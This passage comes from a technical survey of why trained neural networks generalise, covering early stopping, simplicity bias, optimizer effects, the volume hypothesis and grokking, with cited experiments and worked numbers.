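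Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theory with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, its validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would therefore have produced a less accurate classifier. However, training past pass 400, when the network had almost fitted the training set, reduced the validation error only from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent.

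The theorem extends only partly to deeper networks. Vardi describes results for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The weights of these networks approach a direction that satisfies necessary conditions for a maximum margin, but the margin there may not be even a local maximum. *Position* (2026) cites experiments by Lyu and Li in which margins kept growing in small image networks. Networks with skip connections, including transformers, are generally not homogeneous, and Vardi calls the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks poorly understood.

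### Early stopping as a filter

The results so far describe the model at the end of training. For linear regression, we can also calculate what the model has learned at every step.

Training inputs vary more along some directions than others. Let λ be the average squared size of the inputs along one direction. (Formally, it is an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, where X holds the n training inputs.) Let w* be the weight along that direction that fits the training data best. The gradient of half the squared error is λ(w − w*), so a step of size η multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηλ. Starting from zero, the fraction of w* learned after t steps is

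1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

Early stopping therefore leaves directions with small λ less fully learned than those with large λ. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty μ on squared weights, has a similar effect. It learns a fraction λ/(λ + μ) along each direction, and the two methods roughly match when μ = 1/(ηt). The table uses η = 0.1.

| λ | Learned after 100 steps | Ridge with μ = 0.1 | Learned after 1,000 steps | Ridge with μ = 0.01 |
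|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 91% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 63% | 50% |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that when gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the expected squared error of its weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with the matching penalty. If both methods are tuned as well as possible and their errors are averaged over possible true weights, the ratio is at most 1.22.

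The match becomes exact if each direction has its own penalty. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) showed this in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* for steps of ordinary size. In the table's example, stopping after 100 steps is equivalent to a penalty of 0.095 along the direction with λ = 0.01 and 0.00003 along the one with λ = 1.

This kind of learning is gradual. Reaching 90 per cent learned along one direction takes about 22 times as many steps as reaching 10 per cent. In the two-weight network described earlier, with a starting value of 0.001, it takes only 1.9 times as many.

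The total loss can also follow a power law. Suppose the k-th direction has λ = 1/k² and all the true weights are equal. After t steps, the model has learned roughly the first √(ηt) directions, and the remaining loss is proportional to 1/√(ηt). Training for 100 times as many steps reduces the remaining loss to a tenth, with no sudden gain along any direction.

### A simpler function or an unfinished one

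Early stopping improves predictions when the later part of training mostly fits noise. Let b be the true weight along a direction, f the fraction learned, n the number of examples and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. By a formula from Ali and colleagues, the expected squared error of the weight is

b²(1 − f)² + f²σ²/(nλ)

The first term measures the signal the model has not yet learned, and the second measures the noise it has fitted. Noise adds the most error where λ is small, because the training inputs vary too little along that direction to determine the weight accurately.

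With λ = 0.01, n = 100, σ² = 1 and b = 0.5, the error is 0.25 before training and 1.00 after complete training. It is lowest, at 0.20, when the model has learned a fifth of the weight, which takes about 220 steps at η = 0.1. Stopping there gives a smaller and more accurate function than complete training does.

Without noise, the second term disappears and the error falls throughout training. Stopping early still gives a smaller function, but only because the model has not finished learning. The same is true when the signal is strong. With b = 5, the error is lowest after about 3,300 steps, at just under 1, while stopping after 220 steps leaves an error of about 16.

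Sonthalia and colleagues proved that when the labels are noisy and the step size is constant and small enough, some finite stopping time is at least as good as any later one, on average over possible true weights. They also showed that early stopping does not help if training already includes a strong enough ridge penalty. Both results concern averages, and a single stopping time cannot suit every direction, because if an important pattern lies along a direction with small λ, stopping early loses it along with the noise.

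### Networks learn simple structure first

Neural networks are not linear, but they also tend to learn simple patterns first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could explain. They calculated how much information the network's predictions gave about the correct labels, and then how much of this remained for someone who already knew the linear classifier's predictions. The difference is the part the linear classifier explains.

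On one task, a network had to tell the first five categories of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When it became as accurate as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80 per cent of the network's performance. A random classifier of the same accuracy would explain 31 per cent. This comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers chose the one that best matched the network. When the network had fitted every training example, the linear classifier still explained about as much of its performance as before.

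Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) extended this evidence to language models in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They built artificial text that kept only simple statistics of real text. One kind matched how often each token occurs, and another matched how often each token follows another. They measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on this text throughout training.

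The loss on artificial text that matched only single-token frequencies reached its first low point earlier than the loss on text that matched token-pair frequencies, though both did so within the first few hundred steps. The losses then rose until about step 1,000, as the models learned to predict structure that the artificial text lacked. In larger models the losses later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the statistics from the preceding text. These results varied little with the random seed.

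Belrose and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures of one category that had been edited to have the average colours and pixel correlations of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40 per cent of the edited pictures to the second category, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to such edits.

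These experiments show the order in which networks learn, but not which of several equally good solutions they reach. A network can learn word frequencies first and still end up with a very complicated function.

The order of learning affects the shape of gains because learning simple parts can help a network learn harder ones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, study this with a quantity called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one input to those before it, while the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that training time grows as the number of inputs raised to the power of the leap, or to the power of 2 if the leap is 1, and they proved a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks.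 If they are right, a task with useful intermediate parts produces several smaller gains, while one without them produces a longer plateau and then one large gain.

### Whether training needs randomness

Many researchers have argued that SGD's random batches steer networks towards solutions that generalise. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images in every step.

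| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many passes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Training for longer and limiting the gradients closed about nine-tenths of the gap, so most of the gap came from unfinished or unstable training of the plain full-batch network. The gradient penalty copies a known side effect of SGD, which pushes the weights towards regions where each batch's gradient is small. Adding the same penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy, as expected if SGD already has this effect.

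These runs still used randomly cropped and flipped images. When Geiping and colleagues replaced these with a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent and SGD 95.20. Random batches are not necessary for good generalisation on this task, though they take much less computation. The experiment doesn't show that the training method is irrelevant, since the researchers had to deliberately reproduce SGD's side effect.

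Step size can also affect which solution gradient descent reaches. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, any curvature above 20 makes this distance grow, so gradient descent cannot settle at such a minimum.

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, show that a minimum's stability under SGD also depends on whether the training examples curve the loss in the same directions. In a two-layer network, a solution that stores each example in its own neuron is less stable than one that uses shared features. They found that adding random noise to the weights doesn't change which minima are stable, which supports the view that randomness alone is not what matters. Their analysis covers only the neighbourhood of a minimum and uses a simplified loss.

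### Adam and SGD learn different functions

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which changes gradient descent's bias toward simple functions. Adam divides the recent average gradient for each weight by that gradient's typical size. If the gradients for two weights are 1 and 0.01, SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about the same distance.

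Adam undoes much of the filtering described above. Suppose that two weights must both grow from 0 to 1, and that the inputs have variance λ = 1 along the first and λ = 0.01 along the second. After 100 steps of size 0.1, gradient descent has moved the second weight less than a tenth of the way. A simplified form of Adam that moves every weight by 0.01 per step would bring both to 1 in the same 100 steps. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam did not reach the maximum-margin boundary on a small dataset where gradient descent did.

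In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam on data where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. Two-layer networks trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary, and those trained with Adam learned a bent one. The researchers proved this for a simplified Adam without momentum, assuming unlimited data and a simplified loss. In their test with 5,000 examples, Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate.

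The difference was much larger when a simple feature became misleading. In one task, networks had to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. In training, every 0 had a red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green patch. When Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours in the test images, the network trained with SGD scored 66.6 per cent and the one trained with Adam scored 86. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5 per cent of images, compared with 84 per cent for the Adam network.

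The choice of optimizer could also affect scaling curves. Vasudeva and colleagues cite research by Kunstner and others that attributes Adam's advantage on language to SGD's difficulty with rare classes, such as uncommon words. If Adam narrows the gap between when it learns common and rare skills, it would change the slope of the average loss, but none of these experiments measured this effect.

### When a simple feature hides a useful one

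Simple features are often the right ones to learn, but a network that finds an easy feature may make little use of a harder, more reliable one. Vasudeva and colleagues cite experiments by Shah and others in which networks trained with SGD relied on simple features even when complex ones predicted the answer equally well or slightly better. For example, a model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other may rely on words such as "not", which are common in contradictions but don't guarantee them.

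This can hide an ability almost completely, as one dataset shows. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determines the correct label, and the digit agrees with that label 95 per cent of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues tested networks on groups of images that included cases where the digit and vehicle disagreed. On the worst group, networks trained with SGD scored 0.8 per cent and those trained with Adam scored 14 per cent.

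They then retrained only the last layer, using data in which all the groups were equally common, and the scores rose to 71 and 85 per cent. So the networks had already learned a good deal about vehicles, but their last layer had made almost no use of it. A little further training can raise a score steeply by making the network use features it has already learned. Here the balanced data also gave the last layer new information about which feature to rely on.

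Whether a weaker preference for simplicity helps can depend on the task. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted this preference in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They measured it by how much more the models responded to coarse patterns than to fine detail. Models with a stronger preference for coarse patterns did better on images unlike those in training, while models with a weaker one better resisted small changes designed to fool them.

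This does not necessarily contradict the results for Adam, where the less simple network coped better with new conditions. The studies measure simplicity differently and change the test images in different ways. A coarse pattern helps if it remains reliable in new images, but relying on a coloured patch causes errors once the patch's meaning has reversed.

### Models that see most of their text once

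Large language models meet few of the conditions for the exact results. The minimum-norm result requires a linear model that interpolates its data, and the maximum-margin result requires a training loss that goes to zero. A model that sees most of its text only once neither interpolates its data nor reaches zero loss. Developers also train these models with Adam, while the results assume plain gradient descent. The results may apply better when developers fine-tune a model over many passes on a small set of examples, since the model can then come close to fitting them all.

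The filter is more useful as an analogy. Stopping a language model's pre-training early leaves weak or rare patterns unlearned, much as stopping linear regression early leaves directions with small λ unlearned. But when nearly every batch contains new text, further training usually lowers the loss on unseen text as well. Stopping early then mainly saves compute, and the resulting function is more undertrained than deliberately simple.

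The order of learning carries over best to language models, because Belrose and colleagues observed it in models of very different sizes, and it does not require interpolation. Their tests cover only simple statistics of tokens, so the order cannot be used to predict when a particular ability will appear. But it suggests that a language model of any size, if stopped early, will tend to have learned the common, simple patterns and not the complex ones.

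## What the architecture contributes

Trained networks may favour simple functions partly because of their architecture, the way their layers are built and connected, and not only because of gradient descent. The architecture determines which function each setting of the weights produces. If most of the settings that fit the training data produce simple functions, almost any training method that fits the data will tend to find one. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) gave early evidence for this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They trained one kind of image classifier with 11 methods that use gradients and two that do not, and with every method it generalised far better than a linear model.

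### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights, θ, to the function f that the network computes. Many settings can give the same function, so random weights produce some functions more often than others. The prior probability of f, written P(f), is the probability that random weights produce f.

A single neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, can output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be only +1 or −1, there are eight settings. Three of them give the function that always outputs 0, and the other five each give a different function. If all eight settings are equally likely, then of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, one has a prior probability of 3/8, five have 1/8 each and ten have probability 0.

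Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that in larger networks too, the likely functions are simple. They rely on a general bound by Dingle and others:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of f in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability that f can have.

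Ideally, K is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function, but no algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers use stand-ins. Valle Pérez and his co-authors mainly use Lempel-Ziv complexity. They write a function's outputs as a string of zeros and ones, count the distinct chunks that a compression algorithm finds in it, and multiply by the logarithm of the string's length. They also try the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, and the share of inputs for which a small change flips the output. These measures correlate but do not always rank functions in the same order.

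The bound holds because likely functions have short descriptions. Given the map, we can calculate each function's probability and give more likely functions shorter codes, using about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. The code and a description of the map together specify f, so f cannot be much more complex than the two combined. A function that comes up once in a thousand tries needs only about 10 bits beyond the description of the map. The argument therefore requires the map to be simple, which it is for a standard network.

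The bound limits how likely a complex function can be, but it does not guarantee that every simple function is likely. It would hold even if all functions were equally probable, so experiments are needed to determine whether real networks strongly favour some functions.

### Random networks on Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and his co-authors studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128, or about 3×10^38, possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed

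P = 1/(88.7 × r)

where r is a function's rank from most to least frequent, and 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most frequent function thus takes up about 1.1 per cent of weight space. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the choice of distribution for the random weights made little difference. The formula implies that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion samples can confirm only the top of that range.

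A preference for simplicity also has to be strong enough to outweigh the larger number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability P(f) of a function f falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as those with a complexity of 20 bits.

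In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this balance by weakening the preference for simple functions. They used ten-layer networks with the tanh activation function, for which a wider spread of random weights makes complex functions more likely. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most random weights produced complex functions.

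The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The network with the weaker preference did much worse when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. On MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs, error also rose with the spread of the starting weights.

This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and accuracy, because Mingard and colleagues deliberately changed the preference. However, larger starting weights also change how gradient descent behaves, so the researchers checked whether the prior was responsible by combining it with a measure of how well functions of each complexity could fit the data. This combination predicted quite well the complexity of the functions that training found.

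### Guess-and-check

The simplest way to use such a prior is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network gets every training example right. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains why it can generalise. If the target function has prior probability P, it turns up after about 1/P tries on average. A wrong function may fit the training examples by luck and end the search earlier.

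A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gets m random examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Over about 1/P tries, the chance of accepting a function with an error of ε or more is then at most e^(−εm)/P. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the target is the thousandth most likely function in the Boolean experiment, so that P is 1 in 88,700. Guess-and-check then needs (11.4 + 3.0)/0.2, or 72, examples for a 95 per cent chance of an error below 20 per cent. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, it would need 459 examples by the same formula, although only 128 different inputs exist.

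The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if it changes P. Valle Pérez and his co-authors argue that adding weights hardly changes P once a network is large enough to express every function. If they are right, adding weights helps a network that cannot yet express the target function, but does little once it can.

More data, by contrast, can produce an abrupt gain. Suppose the target has a prior probability of 2^(−20) and nearly all other functions get each example right only half the time. After m examples, the wrong functions that still fit have a total prior probability of about 2^(−m), so guess-and-check returns the target with probability 1/(1 + 2^(20−m)). This probability is 3 per cent with 15 examples, 50 per cent with 20 and 97 per cent with 25. If many wrong functions are nearly right, accuracy rises more gradually.

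Guess-and-check needs little data but an enormous amount of computation. If P is 2^(−100), the earlier standard of accuracy requires only 362 examples, but the search takes about 10^30 tries. Gradient descent fits the data far faster, but it may not find the same kind of function.

### Does gradient descent find typical solutions?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) concluded that, to a first approximation, it is. They trained a network a million times to tell odd digits from even ones, stopping each run when the network had fitted all 10,000 training images. After each run they recorded the network's answers on 100 test images, then compared each set's frequency with its probability under random sampling. They could not run guess-and-check on so many images, so they estimated that probability with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions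 that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide.

SGD had an average error of 1.88 per cent and random sampling 1.61 per cent. In 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs, the network reached a set of answers that random sampling also found. In a separate test on clothing images, the researchers added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. This made the most accurate set of answers more likely both under random sampling and after training, so at least part of the benefit was present before training.

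The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. SGD's error was then 13.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for random sampling, and the shared sets of answers accounted for only 24.3 per cent of SGD's results. They attribute this to a weaker preference among the functions that fit noisy labels.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained real networks by guess-and-check, drawing random weights until a set fit the training data. With few training examples, the test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalise well take up most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. If so, SGD generalises mainly because good solutions are easier to find than bad ones.

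Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 small networks to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD scored 83.6 per cent on new images and guess-and-check scored 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, SGD scored 96.3 per cent, while the score for guess-and-check hardly changed.

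The original starting weights were so large that a network became very confident as soon as it got every training image right. The loss and its gradient were then tiny, so training practically stopped with some images barely on the right side of the decision boundary. Guess-and-check avoids this problem because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant does not change which answer scores highest.

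Peleg and Hein also used networks found by guess-and-check as starting points for SGD. These networks already made no training errors, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. This is strong evidence that typical solutions are worse than the ones SGD finds when there are few training examples. Peleg and Hein used at most 32, so the result does not show what happens with more data. Larger training sets are hard to test this way because a function that guesses at random fits n two-way labels with probability 2^(−n), and the computation needed for guess-and-check therefore rises very quickly with n.

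They also object that the Gaussian process in the 2020 study describes infinitely wide networks, not practical ones. The way it handled labels may matter as much. In the study's main comparison, the Gaussian process treated the labels as the numbers +1 and −1, which favours functions that get the training images right by a clear margin, while guess-and-check accepts a correct answer however narrow the margin.

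### Counting networks by accuracy

Evidence for the volume hypothesis also comes from larger datasets. As Pakman and colleagues report, Yang and others (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most of the weights with low training loss generalised at least as well as those found by highly tuned SGD.

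Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement, so they tested dataset sizes between the two extremes. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. Their base model has 75,958 weights and sorts images into ten categories. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly, which physicists call a density of states.

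Checking all 2^75,958 settings is impossible, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates the counts from a random walk:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few weights, typically three to nine, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
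5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reduce the factor to its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common kinds of network. If one pair of accuracies has a million times as many networks as another, the algorithm has to penalise it a million times as heavily to visit both equally often. The final penalties therefore give the relative number of networks at each pair of accuracies. To save time, the researchers ran several walks in overlapping ranges of accuracy and considered only networks with at most five training errors. The longest computation still took 645 hours.

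The table gives their results for the base model on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. "Random sampling" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image. The last column is the error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
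| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data grow, which would reconcile the earlier studies. The advantage was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for all three of their architectures on both datasets, though it did not shrink at every step. For a deeper network on MNIST, it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

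The conclusion also depends on the metric. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so its relative disadvantage grew. The gap in percentage points narrowed, but partly because both scores were approaching 100 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST, the disadvantage shrank by both measures. The data therefore support a trend towards the volume hypothesis on Fashion-MNIST but leave it uncertain on MNIST, and random sampling did not catch up with gradient descent in any case.

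When the training set was larger, the networks that fit it were also concentrated in a narrower range of test accuracies.

### Width and depth

The argument that larger models are simpler depends on the assumption that training selects simple functions from a larger set. If wider networks also had a larger share of good solutions, randomly sampled solutions would improve with width too. The studies disagree on whether this happens.

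Peleg and Hein found that widening a network clearly improved the results of SGD but barely changed those of guess-and-check. The probability that random weights would fit the training data also stayed the same. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins in wider networks. Even their narrowest network generalised well when SGD trained it on 400 images, so good weights existed in that network, but SGD did not find them with only a few examples. Some of the benefit of size may therefore reflect the limits of the training method.

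In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, doubling the hidden layer's width improved random sampling in five of six cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. It improved gradient descent in all six, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Two widths are too few to show whether such gains are gradual or sudden.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that guess-and-check gets worse with wider layers and better with more layers in matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which each layer is a matrix and the network multiplies them together. In Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, by contrast, more depth always hurt guess-and-check and never helped SGD, while in the binary networks its effect was mixed. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with ample data. The share of good solutions evidently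 depends on the kind of network and task, and these results don't support a general rule about size.

### Transformers on noisy parity

These findings are hard to extend to large language models. Guess-and-check cannot train such models, and they do not fit their training data exactly, so there is no set of perfect fits to sample from. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the bias towards simplicity already present in random networks.

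A more direct approach is to train different architectures on the same task. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The task was a version of the parity problem described earlier, in which half of the input bits determine the label. Paren varied the length of the input and the share of wrong labels.

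With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both architectures reliably learned the rule for 16-bit strings, although they had seen at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. They had therefore found a general rule, even though memorising the examples would have fitted the training data equally well. With 80,000 examples, the MLP could learn the rule for strings of up to 22 bits.

The transformer's training accuracy on 18-bit strings fell from 89 per cent with 8,000 examples to 51 per cent, about what guessing gives, with 80,000. It had enough capacity, because it reached 100 per cent on both training and test data when Paren allowed 100,000 steps. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, test accuracy jumped from 61 per cent with 24,000 examples to 100 per cent with 80,000. These are averages over at least five seeds, so the 61 per cent may combine runs that learned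 the rule with runs that did not.

Prior probability alone is unlikely to explain these results. Specifying which 8 of 16 input bits matter takes about 14 bits of information, and specifying 11 of 22 takes about 20. If a rule's prior probability were close to 2^(−20), guess-and-check would need fewer than 200 examples for a 95 per cent chance of an error below 10 per cent. Yet the MLP did not reliably learn the 22-bit rule from 8,000 examples. Either random networks produce parity rules much less often than their short descriptions would allow, or gradient descent has trouble reaching them. The transformer's failure on its training data suggests that gradient descent is the problem, at least in that case.

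MLPs often memorised wrong labels, whereas wrong labels made transformers more likely to learn the underlying rule. Transformers were also more sensitive to input length. In another test, Paren gave the models five easy clues that were each right 60 per cent of the time and one harder clue that was always right. When every batch contained new examples, MLPs learned to use harder clues than they had with 8,000 fixed examples, but transformers often did worse.

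Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the models differed in more than architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and a different learning rate. Paren also used weight decay and dropout only for the transformers. Both techniques discourage memorisation, so they could explain some of the transformers' resistance to wrong labels.

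## Memorising first, generalising later

A network that has memorised its training data can still switch to a general rule if training continues, because training may keep favouring simpler solutions among those that fit the data perfectly. Researchers call this switch grokking when test accuracy rises suddenly, long after training accuracy has become perfect. Grokking is the clearest case of a preference for simple solutions producing an abrupt gain.

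### Arithmetic on a clock

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In division modulo 97, 5/3 is 34, because 34 × 3 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. There are 9,312 such equations. The network received each number as a symbol with no indication of how it related to the others. It trained on a random half of the equations and had to complete the other half.

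Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the data barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become almost perfect. On a logarithmic axis, this looks like a sudden jump after a long wait. On a linear axis, the rise would fill most of the plot, so the delay in this run is more remarkable than the steepness.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of all equations, removing another 1 per cent of the equations lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 per cent would make it five to eight times longer. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step,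 networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. On the formula x³ + xy² + y, networks never generalised within the step limit, even with 95 per cent of the equations.

### A circuit that grows before accuracy jumps

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, trained with weight decay on 30 per cent of all pairs. Its method was trigonometric. For a frequency k, the network turns a number a into the angle 2πka/113, represented by its sine and cosine. It combines the angles for a and b, then scores each possible answer c by

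cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. If the frequency k is 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, almost a full turn. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores only 1.4.

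Removing any one of these frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues used this result to define two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before a sudden change in performance and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the training loss when they are removed, so it rises as the network starts to depend on them.

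| Epochs (passes through the data) | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network memorised the data first, then built the trigonometric circuit over thousands of epochs while test loss stayed flat. Test performance improved only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. On a new sum, the memorising part of a network can give a wrong answer a high score. If that score falls steadily from 6 to 4 while the circuit's score for the right answer rises from 4 to 6, the network's choice flips halfway. All-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the sudden improvement, because test loss is continuous and also dropped suddenly. The sum of squared weights also fell faster in the last phase, so the network itself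 was changing more quickly.

Like the progress measure for sparse parity, these measures require knowing the solution in advance, here the five frequencies that the finished network uses. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, partly overcame this problem for tasks with a known symmetry, such as modular addition. From the task alone, they calculated a subspace, a limited set of directions, in which they expected the general solution to lie. A network confined to this subspace generalised in 150 steps instead of 64,050, before it had fitted its training data. When they removed the subspace, accuracy stopped at a limit they had also calculated in advance. In ordinary training, the network moved towards the subspace during the delay. These results are strong evidence that the delay is a search for the subspace, but calculating the subspace requires a mathematical description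 of the task, which nobody has for most language abilities.

### Why the general circuit wins

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed a reason for the switch. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so training favours the circuit that produces more confidence for the same sum, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

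A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so the total squared weight it needs grows with the dataset. A general circuit already produces correct answers for new examples, so it needs the same amount however large the dataset is. Suppose that, at a fixed level of confidence, memorising takes 0.1 units of squared weight per example and the general circuit takes 200 units in total.

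| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general circuit | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 200 | memorising |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | memorising |
| 2,000 | 200 | 200 | equal |
| 4,000 | 400 | 200 | general |

The critical dataset size here is 2,000. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so it leaves the critical size unchanged.

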